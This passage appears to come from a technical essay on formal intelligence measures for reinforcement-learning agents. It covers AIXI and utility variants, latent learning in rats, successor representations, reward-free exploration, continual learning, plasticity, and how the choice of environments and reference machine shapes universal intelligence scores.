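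If 0 is a possible reward and no reward is negative, the worst continuation is 0 forever, which has the same value as death. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet integral then equals AIXI's usual value. If rewards can be negative, the two interpretations of the missing probability give different values again. An agent that interprets it as the chance of death may seek death because it ends the losses, while a pessimistic agent expects the worst losses to continue.

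Wyeth and Hutter prove that a best policy exists for every continuous utility function u. Continuity means roughly that events far enough in the future make almost no difference, which rules out Mennen's button. Their result on computability favours treating missing steps as ignorance rather than death. If u is continuous and never negative, and can itself be approximated from below, a program can produce rising estimates that converge to an agent's value, although nobody can tell how close the latest estimate is. Under the ignorance reading, each estimate assumes the worst case for missing steps, so finding that a hypothesis continues for another step can only raise it. If missing steps count as death and rewards can be negative, the same discovery can lower the estimate, and the method fails in general.

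Neither result makes the best policy computable. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death, and they concede that treating it as ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism. The designer therefore has to choose how to interpret it as part of specifying the agent's goal.

### Whose utility a test should count

Defining an intelligence measure for these agents is formally easy. One replaces the reward-based value in Υ with the expected utility:

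Υ_u(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V_u(π, μ)

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, had already scored agents in this form, with a designer's probabilities in place of the weights. They treat the utility function as external to both the agent and its environment. It defines the designer's problem, and the agent need not represent it.

Such a score measures how well an agent's behaviour serves u, which may not be what the agent pursues. A knowledge-seeking agent that has worked out the coin game has no reason to win it, so it would do badly if u counted wins. Scoring each agent by its own utility function is no better, because every policy is optimal for some utility function. Any agent would get a perfect score from a utility function that gives 1 to every history in which the agent follows its own policy and 0 to all others.

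*Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure* suggests averaging over utility functions, with simpler ones weighted more, so that the tester need not know the agent's own. (Ben Goertzel's measure likewise weights goals as well as environments.) But if the agent is not told which function applies, the average says little about it. For every u with values from 0 to 1 there is an opposite function, 1 − u, which takes only a few more or fewer bits to describe. If both have the weight p, their joint contribution is

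p · V_u + p · (1 − V_u) = p

whatever the agent does. Any differences that remain come from small accidents of description length.

The tester therefore has to tell the agent what u is, and in Υ the tester does this through reward. The tester could instead describe u at the start, but this would work only for agents that can read the description, and Legg and Hutter chose rewards partly to avoid assuming language. The agent's inability to observe everything is less of an obstacle for the test, because a tester who runs a simulated environment can compute the utility from states that the agent never sees.

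A tester would not have to explain information gain to an agent built to seek it, but an agent could score well on a measure based on information gain without learning anything. The measure needs a prior, and the tester cannot use the agent's own because many agents have none. If the tester chooses a fixed prior, the score depends only on the history and shows how much an observer with that prior could learn from it. A look-up table that lists the most informative action for every history would get the highest possible score, even though the table never changes as evidence comes in.

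## Learning that needs no reward

A knowledge-seeking agent learns without external rewards, but it still maximises a quantity that its designer chose. Some experiments suggest that animals can learn without any reward. In 1929 the psychologist H. C. Blodgett introduced the term latent learning for learning that does not yet show in an animal's behaviour. Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik published the best-known test of it a year later.

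### Rats in a maze without food

Tolman and Honzik ran three groups of hungry rats through a difficult maze on successive days and counted their wrong turns. One group found food at the end every day, and another never did. The third found no food for the first ten days and then found it every day.

*Psych in Real Life*, a University of Central Florida teaching page, gives approximate results. By day 7 the two unfed groups were making about 20 wrong turns per run, and the fed group was ahead of both. On day 11 the third group still did no better than the rats that never got food, because it could not know about the food before reaching it. On day 12 it made about as few wrong turns as the rats that had found food from the start. The rats that never got food were still making more than 15 at the end. Ormrod (2008), in *Studying Cognitive Phenomena with Behaviorist Techniques*, adds that the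 third group went on to do better than the first, and that the unfed rats had also improved somewhat.

Thorndike's law of effect does not predict such a sudden change. If food teaches a rat by strengthening what it has just done, one meal should strengthen every turn in that day's run, including the wrong ones. The third group should then have improved gradually from day 11, as the first group did from day 1. Tolman concluded that the rats had been learning the maze all along, and that food affects performance, which is how an animal uses what it knows.

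Ormrod describes another experiment, by Elliott, in which reward changed performance in the opposite direction. Rats that ran a maze for bran mash, a favourite food, were faster than rats that ran it for sunflower seeds. On the tenth day Elliott switched the first group to sunflower seeds, and it became slower than the group that had received them from the start. The rats presumably still remembered the maze, but they had come to expect better food at the end of it.

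A TD learner in Tolman and Honzik's third group would have learned nothing in the first ten days. If its estimates start at zero and every reward is zero, each correction is

α · [0 + γ · 0 − 0] = 0

On day 11 it would be identical to a learner that had never seen the maze. The first food would raise only its estimate for the last position before the food, and each later run would carry the increase back about one more position. AIXI would behave like the rats. Each corridor it saw would change the weights of its candidate environments, even if it found no food there, so it could plan a route once food appeared.

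### Was the maze really unrewarded?

The unfed rats may have had unintended rewards. Philip Jensen (1957) points out in *The Effects of Blinds and Frequency in Latent Learning* that rats soon avoid blind alleys even without food, sometimes within fifteen minutes. A blind alley confines a rat, so leaving or avoiding one could itself be rewarding.

The psychologists Paul Meehl and Kenneth MacCorquodale used a small difference of this kind to explain the sudden improvement. In their account, the unfed rat forms a slightly stronger habit of taking the correct turn than the wrong one. When it finds food, the maze begins to arouse a drive for food, which multiplies the strength of both habits. If the habits have strengths of 1.2 and 1.0 and the multiplier rises from 1 to 10, the difference between them grows from 0.2 to 2. The rat's errors then drop abruptly, although it has learned very little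 that day.

Philip Jensen tried to distinguish between the explanations using 77 rats and a maze whose alleys he could block. In his first study, some rats explored a maze with blind alleys for six hours over two days, while others stayed in a small practice maze. When he later put food in the larger maze, the rats that had explored it did better. In the second study, the rats explored only the correct path, with the blind alleys closed off. In the third, the maze had many routes to the food and no blind alleys. Exploring gave the rats no advantage in either study. Jensen concluded that the rats in the first study had mainly learned to avoid blind alleys.

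The third study is weaker evidence against a mental map than it seems, because a map saves a rat fewer steps when many routes lead to the food, which makes its benefit harder to detect in a small group. But Jensen's criticism of experiments like Tolman and Honzik's is sound. Rats that get food from the first day and rats that get it later differ in hunger, handling and experience of the maze, and no control group removes all of these differences.

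*Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps* (Jensen, 2006) reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks and found that many wrongly presented the latent learning experiments as unequivocal proof that learning needs no reinforcement. In another of Tolman's experiments, from 1946, rats seemed to choose a short cut they had never used. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, a meta-analysis by Duvelle and Grieves, found that this result replicates poorly.

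Rats can therefore learn something about a maze without food, but the experiments do not show that they can learn without any reward, because an experimenter cannot withhold the relief of leaving a dead end. The designer of a simulated agent can set every reward to exactly zero.

### The successor representation

A TD learner's estimates combine two facts, where the agent tends to go and what it receives there. The successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, stores the first fact separately. Suppose an agent follows a fixed policy in an environment with finitely many states. Let P be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under that policy, r the list of rewards for being in each state, and V the list of values. The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of what follows:

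V = r + γPV

Moving the last term to the left gives (I − γP)V = r, where I is the identity matrix, with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Therefore

V = (I − γP)⁻¹ r

The matrix M = (I − γP)⁻¹ is the successor representation. It contains no rewards. Each entry is the expected number of visits to one state when the agent starts from another, with later visits discounted.

Suppose an agent alternates between two states, A and B, and γ is 0.5. Then

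P = [0, 1; 1, 0]

M = [4/3, 2/3; 2/3, 4/3]

where a semicolon separates the rows. Starting from A, the agent is in A at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, which gives 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3 discounted visits. It is in B at the other steps, which gives 1/2 + 1/8 + … = 2/3.

The agent can now use multiplication to work out the values of A and B for any list of rewards, without visiting either state again. If A gives a reward of 1 and B gives 0, the values of A and B are 4/3 and 2/3. If the rewards are swapped, the values become 2/3 and 4/3. If A gives 3 and B gives −3, the values are 2 and −2.

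The values alone would not allow this. An agent that stays in its starting state forever has the same values as the agent that alternates, 4/3 and 2/3, if the reward is 2/3 in A and 1/3 in B. If A's reward then rises by 1, A's value rises by 4/3 for the agent that alternates and by 2 for the agent that stays. A learner that has kept only the two values cannot tell which increase is correct.

An agent can learn M by a rule of the same form as TD learning. When it moves from s to s′, it corrects its prediction of visits to each state j:

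M(s, j) ← M(s, j) + α · [1(s = j) + γM(s′, j) − M(s, j)]

The term 1(s = j) replaces the reward. It is 1 if the agent is in state j and 0 otherwise. The correction is generally nonzero even when all rewards are zero, so this agent would learn during ten days without food.

Menezes, Zeng and Cheng tested this in simulation in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (2026). They placed agents in a grid of 100 squares and in a maze like Tolman's. The agents had 50 trials without reward, then 50 in which reaching the goal gave a reward of 5. These agents then reached the goal faster than agents that were rewarded from their first trial without exploring beforehand. No hidden reward can explain this result, because the simulation contained none during the first 50 trials.

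### One matrix, one policy

M depends on the policy the agent followed while learning it. When the agent above alternates between A and B and only A gives reward, A is worth 4/3. If the agent can stay in A, doing so is worth 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. The matrix learned while alternating is correct for that policy, but it doesn't give this value because it predicts that the agent always leaves A.

This dependence can make the agent reject the best route when rewards change. Suppose a hall has two doors. The first leads to a room with two cupboards, and the agent has learned to go there and open the left one. Now the left cupboard is empty, the right one contains a reward of 1, and a table behind the second door holds a reward of 0.3. With γ at 0.5, the value from the hall is 0.25 for going through the first door and opening the right cupboard, and 0.15 for going to the table. But the agent's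 stored predictions still assume it will open the left cupboard, so it values the first door at 0 and goes to the table. An agent that knew what every action leads to could plan a new policy.

Menezes and colleagues use the same dependence to explain why some kinds of exploration help animals more than others. In an experiment by Karn and Munn, rats explored an unrewarded maze for five days. Rats whose trials ended where food would later appear then learned faster than rats removed from arbitrary places, and both groups did better than rats that had not explored. In a water maze, Sutherland and Linggard first let some rats find a platform in the wrong place. These rats initially took longer to find the correct platform than rats new to the pool, but soon overtook them.

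In the simulations, too, exploration directed at the future goal helped more than random exploration or exploration directed at another place. Part of this advantage came from how Menezes and colleagues imitated the time a rat spends shut in the goal box. They repeatedly replayed a transition from the goal to itself, which raises the predicted number of visits to the goal before any reward appears. The agents needed no reward to learn their maps, but the maps were most useful when the reward later appeared where the agents had directed their exploration.

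### Exploring before the task is known

An agent that must be ready for any task has to learn what follows from every action, including actions that seem pointless. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) work out how much experience this takes. Their environment has S states and A actions, and each episode lasts H steps. In the exploration phase, the agent acts for a number of episodes without seeing any reward. In the planning phase, it receives a reward function, possibly one an opponent designed to be difficult. Without acting any further, it must then compute a policy whose expected total reward is within ε of the best possible.

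The agent cannot learn equally well about all states, because some are very unlikely to be reached under any policy. Suppose no policy reaches a given state with probability above one in a million. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an episode has ten steps, ignoring that state can reduce the expected total reward by at most 0.00001 per episode. Jin and colleagues therefore require good coverage only of states that some policy can reach with probability above a small threshold.

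Their algorithm creates an artificial task for each state and each step of the episode, with a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise. An ordinary reinforcement-learning method finds policies for these tasks. The agent then repeatedly picks one of the policies at random, follows it and records what happens, trying random actions at the policy's target state. It uses these records to estimate the transition probabilities, which let it plan for any reward function it later receives. The method is "reward-free" in the sense that it explores without outside rewards, though it still learns from rewards it generates itself.

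*Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) reports that researchers have since reduced the amount of exploration required. The table leaves out constants, logarithms and terms that matter less as ε shrinks.

| Setting | Number of episodes grows as |
|---|---|
| Reward known from the start | SAH²/ε² |
| Reward-free, minimum for any algorithm | S²AH²/ε² |
| Reward-free, algorithm of Jin and colleagues | S²AH⁵/ε² |
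| Reward-free, best later algorithms | S²AH³/ε² |

Not knowing the reward multiplies the minimum number of episodes by S, the number of states. For one known reward function, the agent needs only one number for each state and action, the average value of what comes next. An unknown reward function could make any next state important, so the agent needs accurate probabilities for all S of them. With 100 states, the agent needs about 100 times as many episodes, which is as many as it would need to explore afresh for 100 known tasks. Exploring before the reward is known therefore saves episodes when there will be many tasks, but wastes them when there will be only one.

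The guarantee for Jin and colleagues' algorithm is looser than the table shows, because their full bound has a second term, S⁴AH⁷/ε. With 100 states and ten steps, this term is larger than the first unless ε is below about a millionth, which is far more accuracy than most tasks need.

A small change in the requirement removes the factor S. In reward-agnostic exploration, the agent still explores without seeing the reward, but the guarantee has to hold only for reward functions fixed before the exploration began, not for every reward function an opponent could devise after seeing the agent's data. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* notes that the difference may appear mild despite the large saving. A tester who writes down the tasks in advance and keeps them secret therefore demands much less of an agent than one who chooses them afterwards.

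These results concern environments small enough to list every state. For larger ones, researchers use a deep version of the successor representation, in which a neural network predicts features of future states, such as parts of an image. If the reward is approximately a weighted sum of the features, then

Q(s, a) ≈ m(s, a) · w

Here Q is the value of taking action a in state s, m is the list of predicted features, and w is the list of weights that defines the task. A new task requires only a new w, but the agent cannot represent a task that depends on something its features omit. Menezes and colleagues' agents used this method when navigating by images, and they also benefited from unrewarded exploration.

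Language models are the most widely used systems that learn first and receive the task later. They train mostly by predicting text, and users then state the task in words. Each prediction error changes the network, so this training has a teaching signal, but the signal does not depend on any user's task.

### Learning with no end point

Even in reward-free exploration, the agent eventually stops exploring, computes a policy and has no further need to learn. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* rejects the idea that learning ends once a solution is found. Researchers usually train an agent on a game such as backgammon or Go until it plays well enough, then consider the learning complete. The standard model encourages this because every Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions has at least one optimal policy that never needs to change. The paper proposes studying agents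 that keep improving and treating learning as adaptation, which resembles Pei Wang's view of intelligence.

Hamidi and Deacon suggest open-ended novelty search as a model of such adaptation. It favours what is new over what scores best, so it has no final answer to converge on.

In Hutter's framework, a changing world is still a single environment μ, so its solution is still a fixed policy, even if the behaviour that policy produces may never settle. Solving and adapting are therefore less opposed than they seem. The proposal matters more for agents that have too little memory to hold such a policy and so have to keep replacing what they know.

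*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) defines precisely what it means for an agent to never stop learning, treating learning as a search among simpler behaviours. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) restates the main definitions. They start with a chosen set of base behaviours, called a basis. The basis generates a set of agents if every agent in the set can be understood as switching between base behaviours by a rule based on the history. An agent stops learning if it eventually adopts one base behaviour for good, and otherwise it learns continually.

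In the coin game, the basis could be the three fixed guesses "zero", "one" and "two". A player that watches biased coins for a while and then always guesses "two" has stopped learning. If the croupier switches between fair and biased coins at unpredictable times, a player that keeps adjusting its guess to recent tosses never stops learning.

The result depends on the basis. If the basis also included the earlier rule of switching from "one" to "two" when double heads become suspiciously frequent, a player that follows this rule forever would have adopted a base behaviour from the first round. It would then never have learned anything, although its guesses would be the same as before. The definition thus makes explicit a choice that Υ leaves out: which changes in behaviour count as learning and which belong to a fixed policy.

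The definition of a continual learner does not mention reward or require improvement. A player that alternates between "one" and "two" whatever the coins show never settles on a fixed guess, so it is a continual learner relative to the three fixed guesses.

Reward enters when Abel and colleagues define continual reinforcement learning as a problem. A problem is of this kind if the best agents for it never stop learning, and an agent's performance, which depends on its future rewards, decides which agents are best. Suppose the croupier uses fair coins half the time, and coins that land heads nine times in ten the other half, changing them seldom but unpredictably. The share of rounds each player wins is then

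| Player | With fair coins | With biased coins | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "one" | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Always "two" | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| Alternates regardless of the coins | 0.375 | 0.495 | 0.435 |
| Always knows which coins are in use | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.655 |

A player can come close to the last figure if the changes are rare enough, but only if it keeps watching the tosses. Neither this player nor the one that alternates ever settles, but the alternating player does worse than one that always says "two". We can tell which kind of endless change is useful only by comparing the players' winnings.

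*Ergodic Risk Measures* points out that this performance measure is risk-neutral because it takes an average. A measure that penalised bad runs could rank a different agent highest, one that might settle on a single cautious behaviour. Whether a problem requires endless learning can therefore depend on how one evaluates the rewards.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* leaves this matter open. It raises the questions of how to measure progress without an optimal solution to compare an agent with, and whether standard tools such as regret still apply. It also quotes Sutton and Barto's textbook description of an agent that always tries to increase its reward but need never reach the maximum. An agent can therefore adapt endlessly and still have reward as its target.

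### Plasticity

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) measures a more basic condition for learning, which is that what an agent observes affects what it does. Empowerment, an older idea, is the greatest influence an agent can have on its later observations through its actions. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) traces it from a measure of how much information a series of actions can carry into a later state to a version that allows the agent to respond along the way. Plasticity reverses the direction of influence. For one agent in one environment, over a whole interaction of N steps, it is

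I(O → A) = Σₙ I(o₁…oₙ; aₙ | a₁…aₙ₋₁)

The sum runs over the steps n from 1 to N. Each term is the number of bits the observations so far provide about the next action, beyond what the earlier actions provide. The formula contains no reward, although a reward the agent can see may count as part of its observations.

Suppose a player watches a fair coin and guesses each toss in advance. If it always guesses "heads", its plasticity is 0. If it always guesses the result of the previous toss, its plasticity is one bit per toss. If it guesses that result nine times in ten and the opposite otherwise, its plasticity is 0.53 bits per toss.

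The environment receives actions and returns observations, so the agent's plasticity is the environment's empowerment, and vice versa. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* also proves that the two compete. For example, a player with two possible guesses can convey at most one bit per toss, and a guess that only repeats what the player has seen conveys nothing new to the environment.

The paper speculates that a system with inputs and outputs is best regarded as an agent exactly when both quantities are above zero. That would include a thermostat, which responds to the temperature and changes it. Plasticity is a much weaker condition than learning in the ordinary sense, because a system can have it while always following the same rule, as the thermostat and the player that repeats the last toss both do.

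More plasticity can also mean worse play. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, guessing the previous result has a plasticity of 0.47 bits per toss and wins 82 per cent of the time, while always guessing heads has a plasticity of 0 and wins 90 per cent. A player that doesn't know the bias needs some plasticity to discover it, but once it is sure, it does best by ignoring individual tosses.

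## How the choice of environments and rewards shapes the intelligence score

In the coin game, the coins and the payments determine whether a player gains anything by responding to the tosses. A score that averages over many environments therefore depends on which environments the tester includes, how much weight each one gets, and what rewards each can give.

### Environments that test nothing

Legg and Hutter describe a complex environment that gives full reward whatever the agent does. Such an environment adds the same amount to every agent's Υ, so it can't distinguish good agents from bad ones, and it makes the differences found in other environments look smaller. Suppose environments of this kind have half the total weight, and two agents average 0.2 and 0.8 in the rest. Their overall averages are 0.6 and 0.9, so the weaker agent appears two-thirds as good as the stronger one, although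 it earns only a quarter as much reward in the environments where its actions matter.

In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) tried to turn Υ into a practical test and found that much of it would consist of environments where the agent's actions don't affect its reward. An environment that always returns the same observation and reward has a very short program on many reference machines, and so gets a large weight. An environment that gives a reward of 1 after the first action and 0 ever after also meets Legg and Hutter's condition on total reward. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe estimated that the sixteen or so environments with a complexity of at most four bits would carry about 95 per cent of the weight.

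High complexity does not make an environment hard either. Suppose an environment has two actions and becomes complicated only after one particular sequence of 20 actions. Its program is long, but an agent that acts at random has about one chance in a million of reaching the complicated part.

Their first remedy is to admit only reward-sensitive environments, in which the agent can always still affect its rewards. A deterministic environment is reward-sensitive within n steps if, after any actions a₁…aₖ, there are two continuations of the same length m, with m at most n, for which

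R(a₁…aₖ b₁…bₘ) ≠ R(a₁…aₖ c₁…cₘ)

The agent's choices must always be able to change R, the total reward for a sequence of actions. A mistake may permanently trap the agent in a worse part of the world, as long as its choices still affect its reward there. Draughts fails this condition because some positions are lost whatever the player does. A tester could fix this by scoring a loss in 45 moves above a loss in 25.

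The condition would make a test more efficient, but it also removes some of the environments that expose AIXI's failure to explore. Hutter's example is excluded because the first action settles all later reward. The environment behind the good enough effect is excluded because its corridors without reward grow longer without limit, so for any fixed n some corridor is too long.

### Balanced environments

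If rewards are never negative, even a random agent's total tends to rise as the test goes on, so a higher total may mean that the agent has learned something or only that the test was longer. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore let rewards run from −1 to 1 and call an environment balanced if a random agent's expected total is 0. The tester can then use the average reward per step. Negative rewards need not be harmful. In a test of apes, the tester could give two pieces of fruit as a high reward, one piece as a middling reward, and nothing as a low reward.

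In their worked example, a robot sees three cells, one holding a white ball and another a black ball, and has one button for each cell. Pressing the button for the white ball's cell earns a reward of 1, pressing the one for the black ball's cell earns −1, and pressing the remaining button earns 0. The white ball is in the first cell half the time and in each of the others a quarter of the time. The black ball is never in the first cell and is equally often in the second and the third.

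| Robot | Average reward per step |
|---|---|
| Always presses button 1 | 1/2 |
| Always presses button 2 | −1/4 |
| Always presses button 3 | −1/4 |
| Presses at random | 0 |
| Presses the white ball's button | 1 |

The environment is balanced, yet the first robot scores 1/2 without using the balls or its rewards. Balance within an environment removes the benefit of acting at random, but a fixed habit can still happen to suit the environment. This lucky gain cancels out only if the same habit loses an equal amount in other environments.

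Hernández-Orallo and Dowe construct classes of environments that meet both conditions. In the simplest class, the agent faces a row of cups, each black or white. Each button the agent presses changes the colour of one cup, and the environment changes another in rotation. The agent receives a reward of 1 when all the cups are white, −1 when all are black, and 0 otherwise. The number of cups measures the environment's complexity.

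A richer class consists of finite state machines, in which three actions move the agent between a limited number of states, each with a fixed reward from −1 to 1. Every state must be reachable. The environment must also be reward-sensitive, meaning that the agent can get from any state to one with a different reward, and balanced, meaning that an endless random walk has an expected reward of 0.

A third class is a nine-by-nine grid whose opposite edges join. Two objects called Good and Evil each repeat their own sequence of moves on the grid, and the agent sees only the four cells next to its own. Hernandez-Orallo (2010), in *A (hopefully) Unbiased Universal Environment Class for Measuring Intelligence*, introduced a class meant to be universal.

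They also replace Kolmogorov complexity with a computable measure, which adds the length of the environment's program to the logarithm of its longest response time over a limited number of interactions. For example, a 20-bit program that takes up to 1,024 computing steps to respond has a complexity of 20 + log₂(1,024) = 30. Environments that respond slowly therefore count for less in the intelligence score.

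Balance is itself an assumption about the world, since random behaviour does badly in many real situations. Suppose a driver who acts at random averages −0.8 and a careful one averages 0.1. A tester can balance this environment by adding 0.8 to every reward and dividing by 1.8. The random driver now scores 0 and the careful one 0.5. The order of the drivers hasn't changed, but the tester has decided how much careful driving adds to the overall score.

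### Agents that ignore their rewards

Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, extend Υ to negative rewards. They include every computable environment in which each agent's expected total reward exists and lies between −1 and 1. The total does not exist if, for example, the rewards alternate between 1 and −1 forever. The extension allows goals that Υ leaves out, such as never opening a certain valve.

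It also gives every agent and environment a mirror image. For a history s, let s̄ be the same history with the sign of every reward reversed. The dual of an agent π and the dual of an environment μ are then

π̄(a | s) = π(a | s̄)

μ̄(o, r | s) = μ(o, −r | s̄)

The dual agent acts as π would if it mistook rewards for punishments and punishments for rewards. The dual environment behaves like μ with the sign of every reward reversed. If π and μ produce a history s with some probability, their duals produce s̄ with the same probability. Therefore

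V(π̄, μ̄) = −V(π, μ)

Since the dual of π̄ is π again, the same rule also gives V(π, μ̄) = −V(π̄, μ).

Suppose a game has two buttons, A and B. Pressing A earns 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second and so on, while pressing B loses the same amounts. In the dual game, A loses and B earns. One player starts with A, repeats its last action after a gain and switches after a loss. The dual player also starts with A, but switches after a gain and repeats after a loss.

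| Player | Value in the game | Value in the dual game | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats after a gain, switches after a loss | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Its dual | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Always presses A | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The sums matter only if the tester gives an environment and its dual equal weight. An ordinary reference machine doesn't guarantee this, because the dual's program may need a few extra bits to reverse the rewards. Alexander and Hutter show how to modify a machine so that the two programs have equal length. Every program must begin with one of two keywords, POS or NEG, each a single bit. After POS, the machine runs the rest of the program as before. After NEG, it reverses the rewards in the history before giving it to the program, and reverses the rewards the program outputs. Swapping the keyword therefore turns any environment's program into a program of the same length for its dual, so K(μ)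 = K(μ̄). Shane Legg and Joel Veness had used a similar bit earlier.

On such a symmetric machine, an agent that ignores rewards has a universal intelligence of exactly 0. The proof has four steps.

1. If π ignores rewards, it acts the same way after s as after s̄. It is therefore its own dual, π̄ = π.
2. The rule V(π, μ̄) = −V(π̄, μ) then becomes V(π, μ̄) = −V(π, μ). Whatever the agent gains in an environment, it loses in the dual.
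3. Both environments have the weight 2^(−K(μ)), so together they contribute 2^(−K(μ)) · [V(π, μ) − V(π, μ)] = 0.
4. If μ meets the condition on total reward, so does μ̄, so every environment in the sum has its partner there. An environment that is its own dual contributes 0, because its value must equal its own negative.

The proof holds whatever the agent does with its observations. A player that learned from the tosses exactly how the coins behave and always made the most likely guess would still score 0, because for every game that rewards right guesses, an equally weighted game punishes them. An agent that read written instructions and followed them perfectly would also score 0 if it ignored its rewards, since the same instructions appear in an environment that punishes following them.

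### Whether zero is the right score

Alexander and Hutter defend the result with the example of an agent that blindly repeats one action. Any reward it earns is luck, and on a symmetric machine equal bad luck in other environments cancels it. They regard the convention that positive numbers are good as arbitrary, so they think a program that defines an environment should have to specify which convention it uses.

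Alexander and Hutter also give an informal argument for the symmetry. Their example is an agent that tosses a coin at the start and acts throughout as π on heads and as π̄ on tails. Swapping heads and tails turns this agent into its own dual but makes no meaningful difference, so the two versions should have the same score. If an agent with a nonzero score can't have the same score as its dual, the coin-tossing agent must score 0, and the scores of π and π̄ must cancel. Alexander and Hutter find this reasonable but do not present it as a law.

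A score of zero is clearly wrong as a measure of learning. Suppose two players guess how many of two coins will land heads, and both know that each coin lands heads nine times in ten. In the normal game, a right guess earns 1 and a wrong guess loses 1, while the reversed game swaps these rewards. The first player ignores its rewards and always guesses "two", so it averages 0.81 − 0.19 = 0.62 in the normal game and −0.62 in the reversed one. The second player uses its first reward to find out which game it is in. If the game is reversed, it then guesses "zero", which is wrong 99 per cent of the time and earns 0.98 on average. After the first round, its average over the two games is 0.80, compared with 0 for the first player. Both players know the same amount about the coins, so the whole difference comes from the single bit that the second player learns about the rewards.

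The score of 0 is more convincing as a measure of what a tester can get an agent to do. The tester sets the task through rewards, so an agent that never uses them cannot take on a new one. But the score depends on the assumption that the agent has no reason to expect one goal over its opposite. A newborn gazelle that runs from lions has an advantage in nature, where injury is nearly always bad. On a symmetric machine, environments that reward being bitten by lions carry as much weight as those that punish it, so this advantage disappears and the gazelle scores 0, whatever its abilities.

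An agent that consistently collects punishments has a negative score. Alexander and Hutter compare such an agent to someone who gets every answer wrong on a true-or-false test, which is as hard as getting every answer right. One could therefore take the absolute value of Υ and assume that the agent wanted the punishments. They consider Υ a valid measure of performance and its absolute value an equally valid measure of the ability to push rewards to an extreme. An agent that ignores rewards scores 0 on both measures.

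### How the reference machine changes the ranking

Symmetry fixes one property of the reference machine, but the machine's other properties also affect the score. Switching machines changes every Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between them. This bound limits how many extra errors a poor choice of machine can cause when predicting a deterministic sequence. Leike explains that AIXI cannot have such a guarantee, because it may never explore enough to correct a bad prior.

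Leike and Hutter prove this with what they call a dogmatic prior. They choose any computable policy π and add a special environment ν to the usual mixture of environments ξ. As long as the agent follows π, ν gives the same percepts with the same probabilities as ξ. If the agent ever departs from π, ν gives a reward of 0 forever. The new mixture is

ξ′ = (1/2) · ν + (ε/2) · ξ

Suppose ε is 0.01. AIXI then gives ν a probability of 1/1.01, or about 0.99. Following π does not change this probability, because ν and ξ make the same predictions while AIXI follows π. Departing from π earns no reward if ν is true, so the expected reward for departing is at most 0.01/1.01, which is just under 0.01. AIXI therefore follows π as long as it expects to earn more than 0.01 by doing so.

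The policy π can be poor. Suppose an agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and π gets only every third bit right. An AIXI with this prior would stick to π and average 1/3, while an agent that guessed at random would average 1/2. AIXI updates its beliefs correctly throughout, but because it never departs from π, it never sees the evidence against ν.

The choice of universal machine can drastically change an agent's Υ. Whatever machine the tester uses, there is another on which one could build an AIXI that gets close to the lowest possible score. An unusual choice of machine by the tester can also give AIXI a low score. Suppose the tester's machine puts 99 per cent of the weight on an environment that gives 0 forever if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would take, and 1 forever otherwise. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, and any agent that starts with a different action scores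 at least 0.99.

Every computable policy, including "do nothing", comes within any chosen distance of the top score for some choice of universal Turing machine, so a high score doesn't require skill or learning. Leike and Hutter construct such a machine by making AIXI follow the policy dogmatically until the remaining rewards hardly count. AIXI built on this machine has the highest score by definition, and the policy scores almost as high because it behaves the same way until that point.

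Even on a fixed machine, an agent that looks up AIXI's first moves in a table scores well without learning. The number of moves the table needs depends on how rewards are discounted. With a discount factor of 0.95, rewards after step 90 make up less than 1 per cent of the possible total, so a table of 90 steps brings the agent within 0.01 of AIXI's score. If each step has four possible percepts, the table must cover about 10⁵⁴ sequences of percepts.

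Requiring that each machine can run the other's programs with only a short translator is not a reliable way to exclude the bad machines as unnatural. The dogmatic machine for ε = 0.01 needs at most 7 extra bits to run the original machine's programs. In the other direction, the translator's length depends partly on the complexity of π, and "do nothing" is a very simple policy. The test also requires a trusted machine for comparison, but which machine to trust is the open question. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory, dependent on the choice of machine. Genewein and colleagues accept that this choice may matter in practice, although theorists often treat it as irrelevant in the limit.

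Leike and Hutter asked what other properties a good machine should have, and Alexander and Hutter offer symmetry as one answer. Symmetry helps somewhat, because "do nothing" then scores 0, halfway between the best and worst scores. But almost all the weight could still go to one game and its dual. Suppose the game starts with a reward of 0.01, then rewards button A and punishes button B. Its dual starts with −0.01, then does the opposite. A rule that presses A after a positive first reward and B after a negative one would score near the top, even if it could do nothing else.

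### Weights that make learning worthwhile

Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, had already shown how to build a machine that makes Υ depend mainly on performance in a single environment. The one-bit program "1" runs the chosen environment μ. Programs that start with between one and n zeros followed by a 1 never halt. The original machine's programs still work, but each must be preceded by n + 1 zeros. The chosen environment therefore has half the possible weight. With n = 10, all the others together have less than a thousandth, so an agent's score lies between V(π, μ)/2 and V(π, μ)/2 + 0.001.

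Equal weights have the opposite problem. Hibbard gives equal weight to all finite state machines of a given size that never return to an earlier state during the test. Every agent then has the same score, the average of the possible rewards. This is a version of the no-free-lunch theorem, under which all search methods perform equally well when averaged over all problems.

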